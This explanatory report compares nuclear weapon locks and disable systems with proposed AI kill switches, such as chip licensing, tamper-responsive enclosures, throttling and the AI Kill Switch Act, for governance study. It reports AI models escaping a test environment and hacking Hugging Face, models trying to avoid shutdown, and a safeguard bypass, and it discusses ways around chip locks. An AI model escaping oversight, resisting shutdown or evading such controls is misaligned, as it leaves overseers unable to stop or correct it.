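# Nuclear weapon locks and disable systems as a model for AI kill switches

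## How nuclear weapons are locked, disabled and protected against capture

Use control is the US military's name for the measures that allow authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use. Some are built into the weapon. A coded lock can block arming, a crew can disable certain warheads on command, and some warheads disable critical parts when their sensors detect tampering. Writers on AI policy cite these devices as precedents for controls on artificial intelligence because the problem is similar. The owner of a dangerous machine wants it to work for some people and fail for others, even if those others physically hold it.

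"Kill switch" is a loose term for any means of stopping AI chips or models from outside. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, usually in a data center. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, which are stored as files that anyone who obtains them can copy. A kill switch for chips would stop the hardware from computing, for instance when a chip's license to run expires. A kill switch for a model would have to stop every copy, wherever it runs.

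### Three devices in the warhead

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, names three devices that designers can build into a warhead. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock in or on the weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Command disable lets someone deliberately disable critical parts of the warhead. An active protection system disables critical parts when its sensors detect tampering. The department's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) cancelled that manual, but *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the department's public handbook on nuclear weapons, covers the same devices in more detail.

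| Device | State of the weapon before anyone acts | What changes it | Can anyone undo the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Locked | A person enters the code | Yes; crews can relock many models |
| Command disable | Able to work | A person activates the feature | Unclear from public sources |
| Active protection system | Able to work | Tampering, with no human decision | Not without replacing or repairing parts |

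When nobody acts, the outcome depends on the system's starting state. A PAL keeps the weapon locked until the code arrives, but command disable leaves the warhead unchanged if the crew dies before giving the command. Active protection covers that case because it needs no one alive or present to trigger it. According to the Department of Defense handbook, neither command disable nor active protection is on every weapon.

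It is unclear how long command disable is meant to last. The handbook describes it as a "non-violent" disabling of essential components that leaves the warhead inoperable, but does not say for how long. William Stevens spent three decades on weapon safety, much of it at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), he defines command disablement more modestly, as a way to put parts of a weapon out of action "for a time delay against a specific threat". On that account, the feature delays use of the warhead, and a weapons plant could presumably restore it.

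Other controls lie outside the warhead. Crews of land-based missiles and ballistic missile submarines need a code from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one for their pre-arming circuit. Some controls involve no electronics. For example, troops can remove a critical component and store it separately until an order arrives. For weapons assigned to NATO allies, the Department of Defense manual required an American unit to keep custody until valid orders came through both the NATO and the US chains of command.

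### Accidents and adversaries

Nuclear weapons also carry safety devices, which resemble locks but serve a different purpose. A strong link keeps electrical energy away from the firing system and opens only for one particular pattern of pulses. A weak link is a part the weapon needs in order to fire, designed to fail before the strong link does in a fire or crash, leaving the weapon unable to fire. Environmental sensors detect whether the weapon has gone through the expected flight conditions, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

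These devices are meant for events like one Stevens describes. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. One came down under its parachute with little damage. The other fell free and broke apart on the ground, but neither exploded.

The handbook gives numerical limits for such cases. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, before the enabling signals arrive, the chance must not exceed one in a million per accident. These limits don't measure how well a weapon resists a thief. Lightning and fire produce electrical signals unrelated to the lock's design, so engineers can estimate how often one would match the right pattern by chance. A thief, however, learns from each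 failed attempt and adjusts the next. Stevens, writing from inside the laboratory, likewise says that the risk of deliberate unauthorized use depends on the threat, and that specialists use scenarios to handle it because they cannot meaningfully state it as a probability.

Sandia therefore kept safety devices and use-control devices apart, in separate hardware and separate engineering groups. Both are normally open switches in the arming circuits, but they should close at different times, so a single switch would do at least one of the jobs badly. A safety switch should close as late as practicable, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, while a use-control switch should close as soon as practicable after proper authorization, so that the weapon is ready.

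Safety and control are not completely separate. The handbook says trajectory sensors contribute to both. A warhead that has not flown its expected path will not arm, whether it has been in a crash or been stolen. Officials also have to judge safety and control together, because a change made for one can harm the other. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) has one standard against inadvertent arming and another against unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means", and it forbids decisions about safety, security or control that ignore the effect on the other two.

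Ross Anderson, a security engineer, sets out the American rule that connects all these devices in *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a chapter of his textbook. The rule is "authorization, environment, intent", and a warhead may detonate only when all three conditions hold:

- **Authorization:** the President, or a lawful successor, has authorized the use of this weapon.
- **Environment:** the weapon has sensed the physical conditions of its proper delivery.
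- **Intent:** the officer commanding the aircraft, ship or unit has unambiguously commanded its use.

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents use without authorization, and a trajectory sensor checks that the weapon is in the expected flight environment. To show intent, two officers must each turn a key at a missile launch console. In current warheads, a human must also provide the signal for one of the strong links, because designers are not allowed to store that signal in the weapon.

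An unlock code is also different from an order to fire. War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, distinguishes authentication codes, which prove that the person giving an instruction is legally entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock a missile or warhead. Even if a president lawfully orders a launch, the warhead stays locked if the enabling code does not reach the unit. A sergeant who learned that code could unlock the warhead with no right to do so.

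### Weapons in allied hands

The coded lock began as a solution to a safety problem. Around 1960 Sandia was fitting warheads with environmental sensors, but soldiers carry demolition munitions to the target, so those weapons have no distinctive flight for a sensor to detect. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that closed when it received a series of pulses from outside the weapon, and these pulses could replace the missing environmental signal. Stevens remarks that they amounted to a code, though not in the cryptographic sense.

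Two of Wilkes's colleagues described the switch that year to Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory. In December 1960 Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which wanted to see how the United States kept custody of the weapons it had assigned to allied forces. According to a passage Anderson quotes, the visitors found alert aircraft on runways in Germany and Turkey, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and fully operational nuclear weapons on board. American control consisted of an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

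After returning home, Agnew saw that the Sandia switch could address the custody problem. The idea took time to gain acceptance. Three high-level committees studied it, and some of their studies recommended relying on guards instead of hardware. The armed services also objected to Sandia's name for the device, "prescribed action link", and insisted on replacing "prescribed" with "permissive".

The decision came in 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) consists of President Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 160, dated June 6, and the advice it rested on, a memo of May 29 from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. (Anderson places the memorandum after the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis came that October.) Wiesner listed four things a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

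1. Stopping a single psychotic individual.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops under high tension or in combat.
4. Making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that has seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the equipment then available would probably stop a lone individual and would certainly deter troops from unauthorized use. But he wrote that no lock could fully deal with forcible seizure until engineers had developed weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

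He also gave Kennedy five options for how widely to install the locks. The narrowest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those with American forces, and was estimated to be complete in August 1964. According to Stevens, the program received an extra $23 million. Some weapons could not easily take the electromechanical lock and were to get mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. Wiesner had no specific hardware to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon.

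Wiesner noted in his memo that any level of command could hold the combination, down to the American custodian standing next to the weapon. If the custodian held it, readiness and control would return to what they had been without the lock.

### From three digits to twelve

The earliest locks were mechanical, with combinations of three digits and later four or five. Some versions let two people each hold half of the combination. The electromechanical PALs that followed were grouped into lettered categories. Category A, for missiles, and Category B, for bombs, both took four-digit codes, and a pilot could operate a Category B lock from the cockpit. Category C took six-digit codes and locked up after too many wrong entries, as late Category B models had. Category D also took six-digit codes but accepted several of them, so one message could unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked.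 Other Category D codes were used for training or to disable the weapon. Category F has a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after repeated wrong entries.

Replacement went slowly, partly because commanders feared that a lock would fail in wartime. According to Anderson, roughly half of the US warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks about twenty years after development began.

Code length and the limit on tries work together, as a little arithmetic shows. A six-digit code has 10⁶, or a million, possible values. Suppose the lock allows ten tries (the ten is only an illustration; the real limits are not public). Someone who guesses ten different codes at random succeeds with probability

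10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

The same ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a four-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance of finding a twelve-digit code. Without a limit on guesses, a patient guesser will eventually find any code, and extra digits only make it take longer. These odds also hold only if whoever set the code chose it at random.

Codes became longer partly because the US needed finer control over which weapons could be unlocked. In the 1960s and 1970s, US doctrine moved from massive retaliation toward measured response, so the president needed to be able to release selected batches of weapons, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany. Maintenance added another requirement, because a technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery must not learn how to unlock the others. Headquarters therefore has to be able to derive each weapon's code from a master code,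 without anyone being able to work out the master code from a single weapon's code. Anderson reports that US systems now do this with public-key cryptography.

Engineers also needed a way to share a code among several people, so that no one could act alone and the death of one would not leave the weapons locked. George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a solution in 1979. In its simplest form, the unlock code is the point where a secret line crosses an axis, and each officeholder receives a different point on the line. One holder cannot work out the code, because countless lines pass through a single point, but any two can draw the line and read it off.

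### Why the weapon ruins itself

Someone can defeat a lock by picking it or bypassing it, and *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) reports that PAL designers saw bypassing as the real challenge from the start. An unbreakable lock would have to withstand every tool a captor could bring, for as long as the captor held the weapon. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory set out instead to make a weapon that became unusable when anyone interfered with its PAL. This is a form of use denial, which means making a captured or tampered-with weapon useless to whoever holds it. The protection then only has to detect the interference and disable the weapon before the captor gets past the lock.

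Armies had long practiced a cruder form of use denial, spiking their guns before the enemy overran them. In the early 1960s, US forces had a manual for destroying nuclear weapons in place with explosives, or with fire as a last resort. On a tour of European sites, Stevens watched troops rehearse this and was impressed by their efficiency, but also thought about the damage a real event would do to the surroundings. The method depended on soldiers judging correctly and in time that capture was imminent. Command disable avoids the explosion but still depends on that judgment, which active protection makes unnecessary.

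According to Stein and Feaver, the Livermore approach had proved workable by 1964, and designers later built it into weapons with Category D and F PALs, but adoption was slow. Sandia took over the work in 1963, and Stevens recounts that within a few years the laboratory had finished its development projects and shelved the technology until a customer wanted it.

A weapon that can disable itself needs a lot of upkeep. Technicians must switch off the tamper protection before authorized maintenance, which requires a separate unlock code that must also be kept secret. The devices that store the codes need similar protection. Anderson describes a control device, carried on airborne command posts, that would blow itself up to protect its keys. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimeter across survived the explosion, so programmers rewrote the software to store every key as two separate components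 more than a millimeter apart on the chip.

Planners also assume a ruthless opponent. According to Anderson, a government willing to steal a shipment of bombs would accept losing several of them, and some of its technicians, to get one that works. Ruining most of the stolen weapons is therefore not enough.

Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even someone who had the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical capability of a national laboratory could not cause a detonation without the code. Nine years later, the Department of Defense wrote in its manual only that PALs "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts from achieving a nuclear detonation".

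The two statements may not conflict as much as they seem. Stein and Feaver were writing about the newest designs, while the manual covered coded locks in general. Delay is also very useful to an organization that intends to retake the weapon. Under the handbook's security standard, forces that fail to keep intruders out must do whatever is necessary to regain control of the weapon immediately, so a lock is sufficient if it holds until they arrive. Still, it is safer to assume that locks only delay intruders, because Stein and Feaver were reporting what insiders believed, and no public test supports that belief.

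An outsider could not run one either, because the evidence is secret. The official texts describe what each device does but not how, and they do not list which weapons have command disable or active protection. Use control has its own classification guide, TCG-UC-3, which Department of Defense officials helped the Department of Energy develop. The broad principles are more open. Anderson notes that the United States has at times offered command-and-control technology to other states, including potentially hostile ones, because it judged that reducing the risk of accidental war mattered more than secrecy.

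## AI chips that need permission to run

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest that in extreme cases several parties could share the "start switch" for large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Chips would begin a run only after every party had approved it with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The paper cites PALs as a precedent and describes them as systems that require several authorized people to unlock a nuclear weapon.

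That description treats two separate controls as one. A permissive action link (PAL) opens for anyone who enters the whole code, even a custodian acting alone. The two-person rule is a procedure that forbids anyone from acting alone. Only some locks support it, by splitting the combination between people.

This weakens the precedent for shared control. PALs show that an owner can withhold permission from whoever physically holds a machine, but not that parties who may disagree can share control of that permission. The two-person rule comes closer, but the two officers at a launch console belong to one chain of command, and the second is there to stop the first from acting without orders. Sastry and colleagues' signatories could be regulators, auditors or an international body, each free to refuse. NATO's requirement for orders through two chains of command is probably the nearest nuclear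 equivalent, but it was a rule for the American custodians rather than a feature of the lock.

The PAL is a much better model for another proposal in the same paper, in which a chip carries a digital certificate that a regulator periodically renews. If the certificate lapses, the chip slows down or stops working.

### Licenses that run out

Researchers at two American think tanks developed versions of this idea in 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described offline licensing, in which a chip runs only while it holds a valid, expiring cryptographic license. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes an operating license enforced by a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip if its license or its firmware (the low-level software that runs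 the device) was out of date. Both groups had export controls in mind, because a smuggled chip would be worth much less if it stopped working when its license expired.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a scheme into three parts. The license permits a certain amount of computing. A meter tracks how much the chip has done, for instance by measuring clock cycles, energy or data moved to memory. When the chip has used up its allowance, a "throttling action" limits it or shuts it down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in RAND's version the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. The basic idea has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock features of processors they already have.

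Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version that some existing chips might receive as a firmware update. Each license is a small file with a chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, signed by the regulator. The chip accepts it only if the signature is genuine, the identity number is its own, and the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then counts down the allowance and halts at zero. The paper's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip running at two billion cycles per second (a round number for illustration), that would last

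10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can request a license by email and load it by hand. To shut the chip down, the regulator stops issuing licenses. An owner who saved unused licenses could keep running the chip for a while, so Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more.

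Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 data-center chip already has the main security features a permission lock needs. It starts only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it can block a return to older versions. Petrie thought a firmware lock might be ready within a year, compared with two to four years for a hardware version. But a firmware lock has few physical defenses, and CNAS warns that commercial chip security generally isn't built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

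### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to fix this by putting thousands of small, independent locks, or "security blocks", on each chip. Every block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the part of the chip it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorizes use.
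3. The authorizer signs a license for that particular number with a private key and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip until another valid license arrives.

Each block does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, so the chip's results are wrong if some blocks stay halted. An attacker would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie aims to reverse the usual situation, in which a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

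The nonce stops anyone from using a license twice, because each license works for only one number. A nonce has 128 binary digits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. To estimate the risk of a repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips that use two licenses per block per day for five years, for a total of 36 trillion past licenses. That total fits 10,000 blocks per chip, not the 1,000 that the paper's footnote states:

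10,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 1,825 days ≈ 36 trillion.

The chance that a new nonce matches an old one is then about 1 in 10²⁵. With 1,000 blocks, the chance would be ten times smaller, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

The locks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors at four or so per gate. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

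10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

Design work and customers' trust are likely to be bigger obstacles than the extra silicon. Thousands of extra blocks complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could stop a customer's chip from working. Each renewal also sends data out of the building, which operators may not like if their data centers are cut off from the internet.

### Why silence means off

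Petrie's design is a dead man's switch, a control that stops a machine when permission is not renewed. Petrie chose it because it needs no "off" signal. A shutdown command would not reliably reach stolen chips, since a thief can hide them, shield them from radio signals and keep them off the internet. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) go further in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, calling expiring licenses the only reliable remote off-switch because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it.

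The chip lock is more like a PAL than like command disable, because the chip stays locked if nobody does anything. It is stricter than a PAL in one way, since its license expires by itself, whereas an opened PAL stays open until someone relocks it.

The drawback is that a broken connection has the same effect as a refusal. Nuclear planners face a similar conflict, known as the always/never problem: a weapon must always work when ordered and never work otherwise. For chips, the balance depends on how long each license lasts. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a lost connection, but a regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous training run might then have to wait days for the licenses to run out. Hourly licenses would stop it sooner, but an outage of an hour or so could idle every law-abiding data center.

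Chips also need permission far more often than weapons do. On Petrie's assumptions, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion licenses a day, or about 230,000 per second. Computers can sign licenses that fast, but the system holding the secret key would have to run around the clock. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licenses. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop for good, because the matching public key is fixed in their circuits. Petrie's remedies include keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together.

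### Enclosures that react to tampering

Other designs place the safeguards outside the chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would seal an AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second processor. This processor would monitor how the chip is used and could enforce rules, including license requirements. If sensors detected tampering, the device would wipe its secret keys. Designers could also have it permanently disable the AI chip.

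An enclosure that destroys the chip when someone tampers with it closely resembles an active protection system in a warhead. Petrie and colleagues' design keeps the tamper response separate from the monitoring processor so nobody can trigger it remotely. A regulator could therefore disable a chip by letting its license expire, but not by ordering the enclosure to destroy it.

The enclosure's purpose determines how strong it must be. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that tamper evidence is enough for checking what chips have done in the past. Seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear materials might work, since an inspector only has to notice that someone interfered. Guaranteeing how chips will be used in the future requires more protection, because the owner could break the enclosure openly and keep using the chip.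 The device has to disable the chip before the attacker gets through, which is the equivalent of use denial in nuclear weapons.

AI chips are hard to seal because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out of the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Nuclear technicians can switch off a weapon's tamper protection for maintenance, but Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an AI chip's enclosure, even for repairs. They suggest sealing in spare chips to cover failures.

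O'Gara and colleagues point out that false alarms are also more troublesome in a large data center. If each chip's enclosure had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day (an invented figure), a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about one false alarm a day. If the response were permanent, the cluster would lose a working chip each time.

IBM and Private Machines already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small cryptographic processors. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, though someone broke an older IBM one. Petrie and Aarne think a nation-state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, but they can't say how much it would cost per device.

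### Slowing a chip down

A chip control can also limit a chip without shutting it down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) and their Princeton colleagues propose circuits that restrict a chip's access to its own memory while it runs. The circuits are meant mainly for a misbehaving AI model with broad access to the computer it runs on. Shutting down the whole chip would also stop any harmless work on it, so operators may hesitate to do that when they only suspect a problem.

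Researchers simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, running the main calculations of language models. Cutting a memory resource to one-eighth of its original level reduced performance by up to 80%. Shrinking the shared cache was the best way to slow the reading of a prompt, while lengthening that cache's delays was the best way to slow the writing of an answer. Six other kinds of work, including scientific computing and graphics, generally slowed down much less.

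Throttling would be a weak defense against a smuggler. If chips keep 20% of their speed, five throttled chips can roughly replace one normal chip, provided the work divides neatly. At RAND's 1%, it would take a hundred. Throttling also needs a trigger, either a detector on the chip or a verified signal from outside. With an outside signal, it resembles command disable and has the same weakness, since someone may block the signal. Throttling makes more sense in a data center whose operators want to slow a model down while they investigate.

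### What exists so far

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware controls in April 2026 and rated each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Embedded off-switches were rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari rated multiparty control of training runs "speculative" and likened it to a two-person rule, which is a better nuclear comparison than a PAL. Ma and Forzani's throttling study is more recent, but its results come from simulation.

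| Chip control | What triggers it | Closest nuclear counterpart | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | License runs out | PAL | Design; the H100 appears to have the main features it needs |
| Embedded off-switch | Licenses run out in thousands of blocks | PAL | Design |
| flexHEG enclosure | Tampering | Active protection system | Design; a related prototype measures power use |
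| Throttling | On-chip detector or outside signal | Command disable, if the signal comes from outside | Simulation |
| Multiparty control | A party withholds its signature | Release through two chains of command | Concept |

Many of the parts exist. Chips already check the signatures on their firmware, and the H100 can prove to an outside party what software it has loaded. But manufacturers built these features for customers who want security, while a license lock has to hold even when the customer tries to bypass it. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

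### Many chips and few guards

A PAL protects a guarded weapon, so it only has to delay thieves until armed forces recover the weapon. Nobody is likely to recover a smuggled chip from an unknown building, so its lock has to hold on its own. But chips go out of date. Petrie and Aarne, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A lock that held until then would have prevented the chip's most advanced uses while they were still practical. A stolen warhead could stay dangerous for much longer.

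The number of chips an attacker needs also helps the defender. A single working bomb could cause a catastrophe, so a thief might pay almost anything to unlock it. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, and Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more. The main adversary he considers is a secret project with $1 billion to spend, which is $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. The locks would defeat the project if breaking each one cost more than that. This assumes the attacker has to start afresh on every chip. A stolen signing key or a flaw in approved firmware could unlock thousands at once, and extra blocks on each chip would not protect against a stolen key.

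*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets a modest goal for chips that need periodic authorization and lock themselves when someone tampers with them. They should reduce the number of working smuggled chips and supplement export controls. That standard is reasonable for chips, because cutting the supply by 90% would matter a great deal, but it would be a poor one for nuclear weapons.

The biggest practical difference is that companies around the world already own AI chips without locks. Kennedy could order PALs for the American weapons in NATO commands because his government owned them all. A government could press chip owners to install new firmware, perhaps as a condition of buying more chips, but that would add only the weaker kind of lock. For locks built into the hardware, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, plus time for older chips to fall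 behind, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. More unlocked chips would be made in the meantime. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run them on unlocked chips, unless the weights are encrypted so that only approved hardware can read them.

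## Shutting down a model that can be copied

A government that fears a particular AI model could order its developer to turn the model off and leave the chips alone. This is the AI counterpart of command disable in a warhead. The main example so far is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026.

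### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The bill applies to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Nikki Bhargava interprets this as covering the leading developers and the first companies to build systems on their models, but not ordinary businesses that use them.

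A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

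The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred, outside of testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended behavior by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
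- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Officials could use the shutdown power before any deaths or damage, but only after something has happened, such as concealment or the appearance of an unintended goal. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes the power more broadly, as a response to a model that "poses a catastrophic risk".

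A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records. It can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it has to obey in the meantime, and it has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. Because the company keeps everything it needs to start the model again, the order fits Stevens's modest description of command disablement as a time delay.

Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so either fine could exceed that. A much bigger company might be able to pay the larger fine, which comes to up to $7.3 billion a year, but the department could also ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

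The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In September, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was planning a separate bill to require a shutdown mechanism. Senators in both parties expected no progress on AI legislation at the time.

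### A gap around testing

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to a recent break-in. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models.

It isn't clear that the bill would have applied. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill exempts testing and covers systems that companies offer to others. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. Officials could argue that the exemption ended when the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) as happening in a "controlled environment".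 That argument would not extend the bill to a model that a company uses only internally.

### The argument from command disable

Neither the press release nor Lieu's article cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. The bill uses the word "nuclear" only in a list of dangerous capabilities. Lieu draws his comparisons from factories, subways, power grids, jet skis, product recalls and the iPhone, which its owner can erase remotely after a theft. The iPhone comparison shows a limit of remote erasure, because erasing the phone does not delete photos that the thief has already copied.

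Someone who did want to argue from command disable to a kill switch for models would need four premises:

1. The dangerous thing is a single object.
2. Its holder knows where it is.
3. Disabling it removes the danger.
4. It does not act to prevent its own disabling.

If all four conditions are met, an order to the holder is enough. A warhead in custody meets them, but whether a model does depends on who has the weights.

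| Premise | Warhead in custody | Model only on its developer's servers | Stolen or openly released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | Yes | In effect; many copies run, but one company controls them | No |
| Known location | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disabling removes the danger | Yes | Largely | No; other copies still work |
| No resistance | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A government action has already taken hosted models offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most powerful models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department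 lifted the controls later that month and Anthropic restored the models. Lieu sees the episode as evidence that officials had to improvise with a trade law. The episode also shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model from its customers and bring it back within weeks.

Disabling a warhead takes one weapon out of use, but stopping a hosted model may also take down every service built on it. The bill would therefore make the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure. The company must also guard the preserved weights, because a thief could still run them.

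Advanced models have already tried to avoid being shut down, according to Semafor. A warhead can malfunction, but it cannot work against its crew. Under the bill, interference with a shutdown is grounds for an emergency order, but the company might have to carry out that order with the mechanism that had just failed. It would need a second way to stop the model that the model cannot access, such as cutting power to the servers.

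### When copies get out

Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August interview that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run (summarized in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because a developer cannot fix a model that other people have already downloaded and changed. The department could revisit this exclusion when it updates the bill's definitions each year, because it would have to consider how companies make weights available. Even then, an American order would have no effect on copies abroad.

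*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run compressed versions on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. Most of these models are not dangerous, but if one were, nobody would have a list of the places where it was running.

Even a very good shutdown effort struggles with large numbers of copies. Suppose 100 copies are running and the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that they stop all of them is

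0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or about 37%.

If the authorities have an independent 99% chance of stopping each of 100 copies, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. For a 99% chance of stopping all 100, they would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each one. Copies that share a host would often stop or survive together. That makes complete success more likely than this calculation suggests, but a failure could leave many copies running.

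Anyone with a surviving copy of a model's weights can make a hundred more, whereas a surviving warhead is still only one warhead. Searchers also can't tell when they have found every copy, because nobody can count the copies of a stolen file the way an army counts its warheads.

A surviving copy still needs chips to run, which limits the damage it can do. The most capable models generally need data-center hardware, so a copy on a hidden hard drive may be harmless for some time. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. A leaked model therefore becomes easier to run over time, unlike a smuggled chip, which becomes less useful for advanced work as it ages. By the time the leaked model is easy to run, though, defenders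 will probably have better models of their own.

### Weights that only approved chips can read

The strongest reply to the copying problem is to make stolen copies unreadable. In the flexHEG design, all data leaving the sealed AI chip passes through a second processor in the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues propose that this processor encrypt a model's weights before they leave, possibly so that only specific other flexHEG devices can decrypt them. A thief could then copy the encrypted file but not run it. If the thief seized an approved device and tried to open it, the device would wipe its keys.

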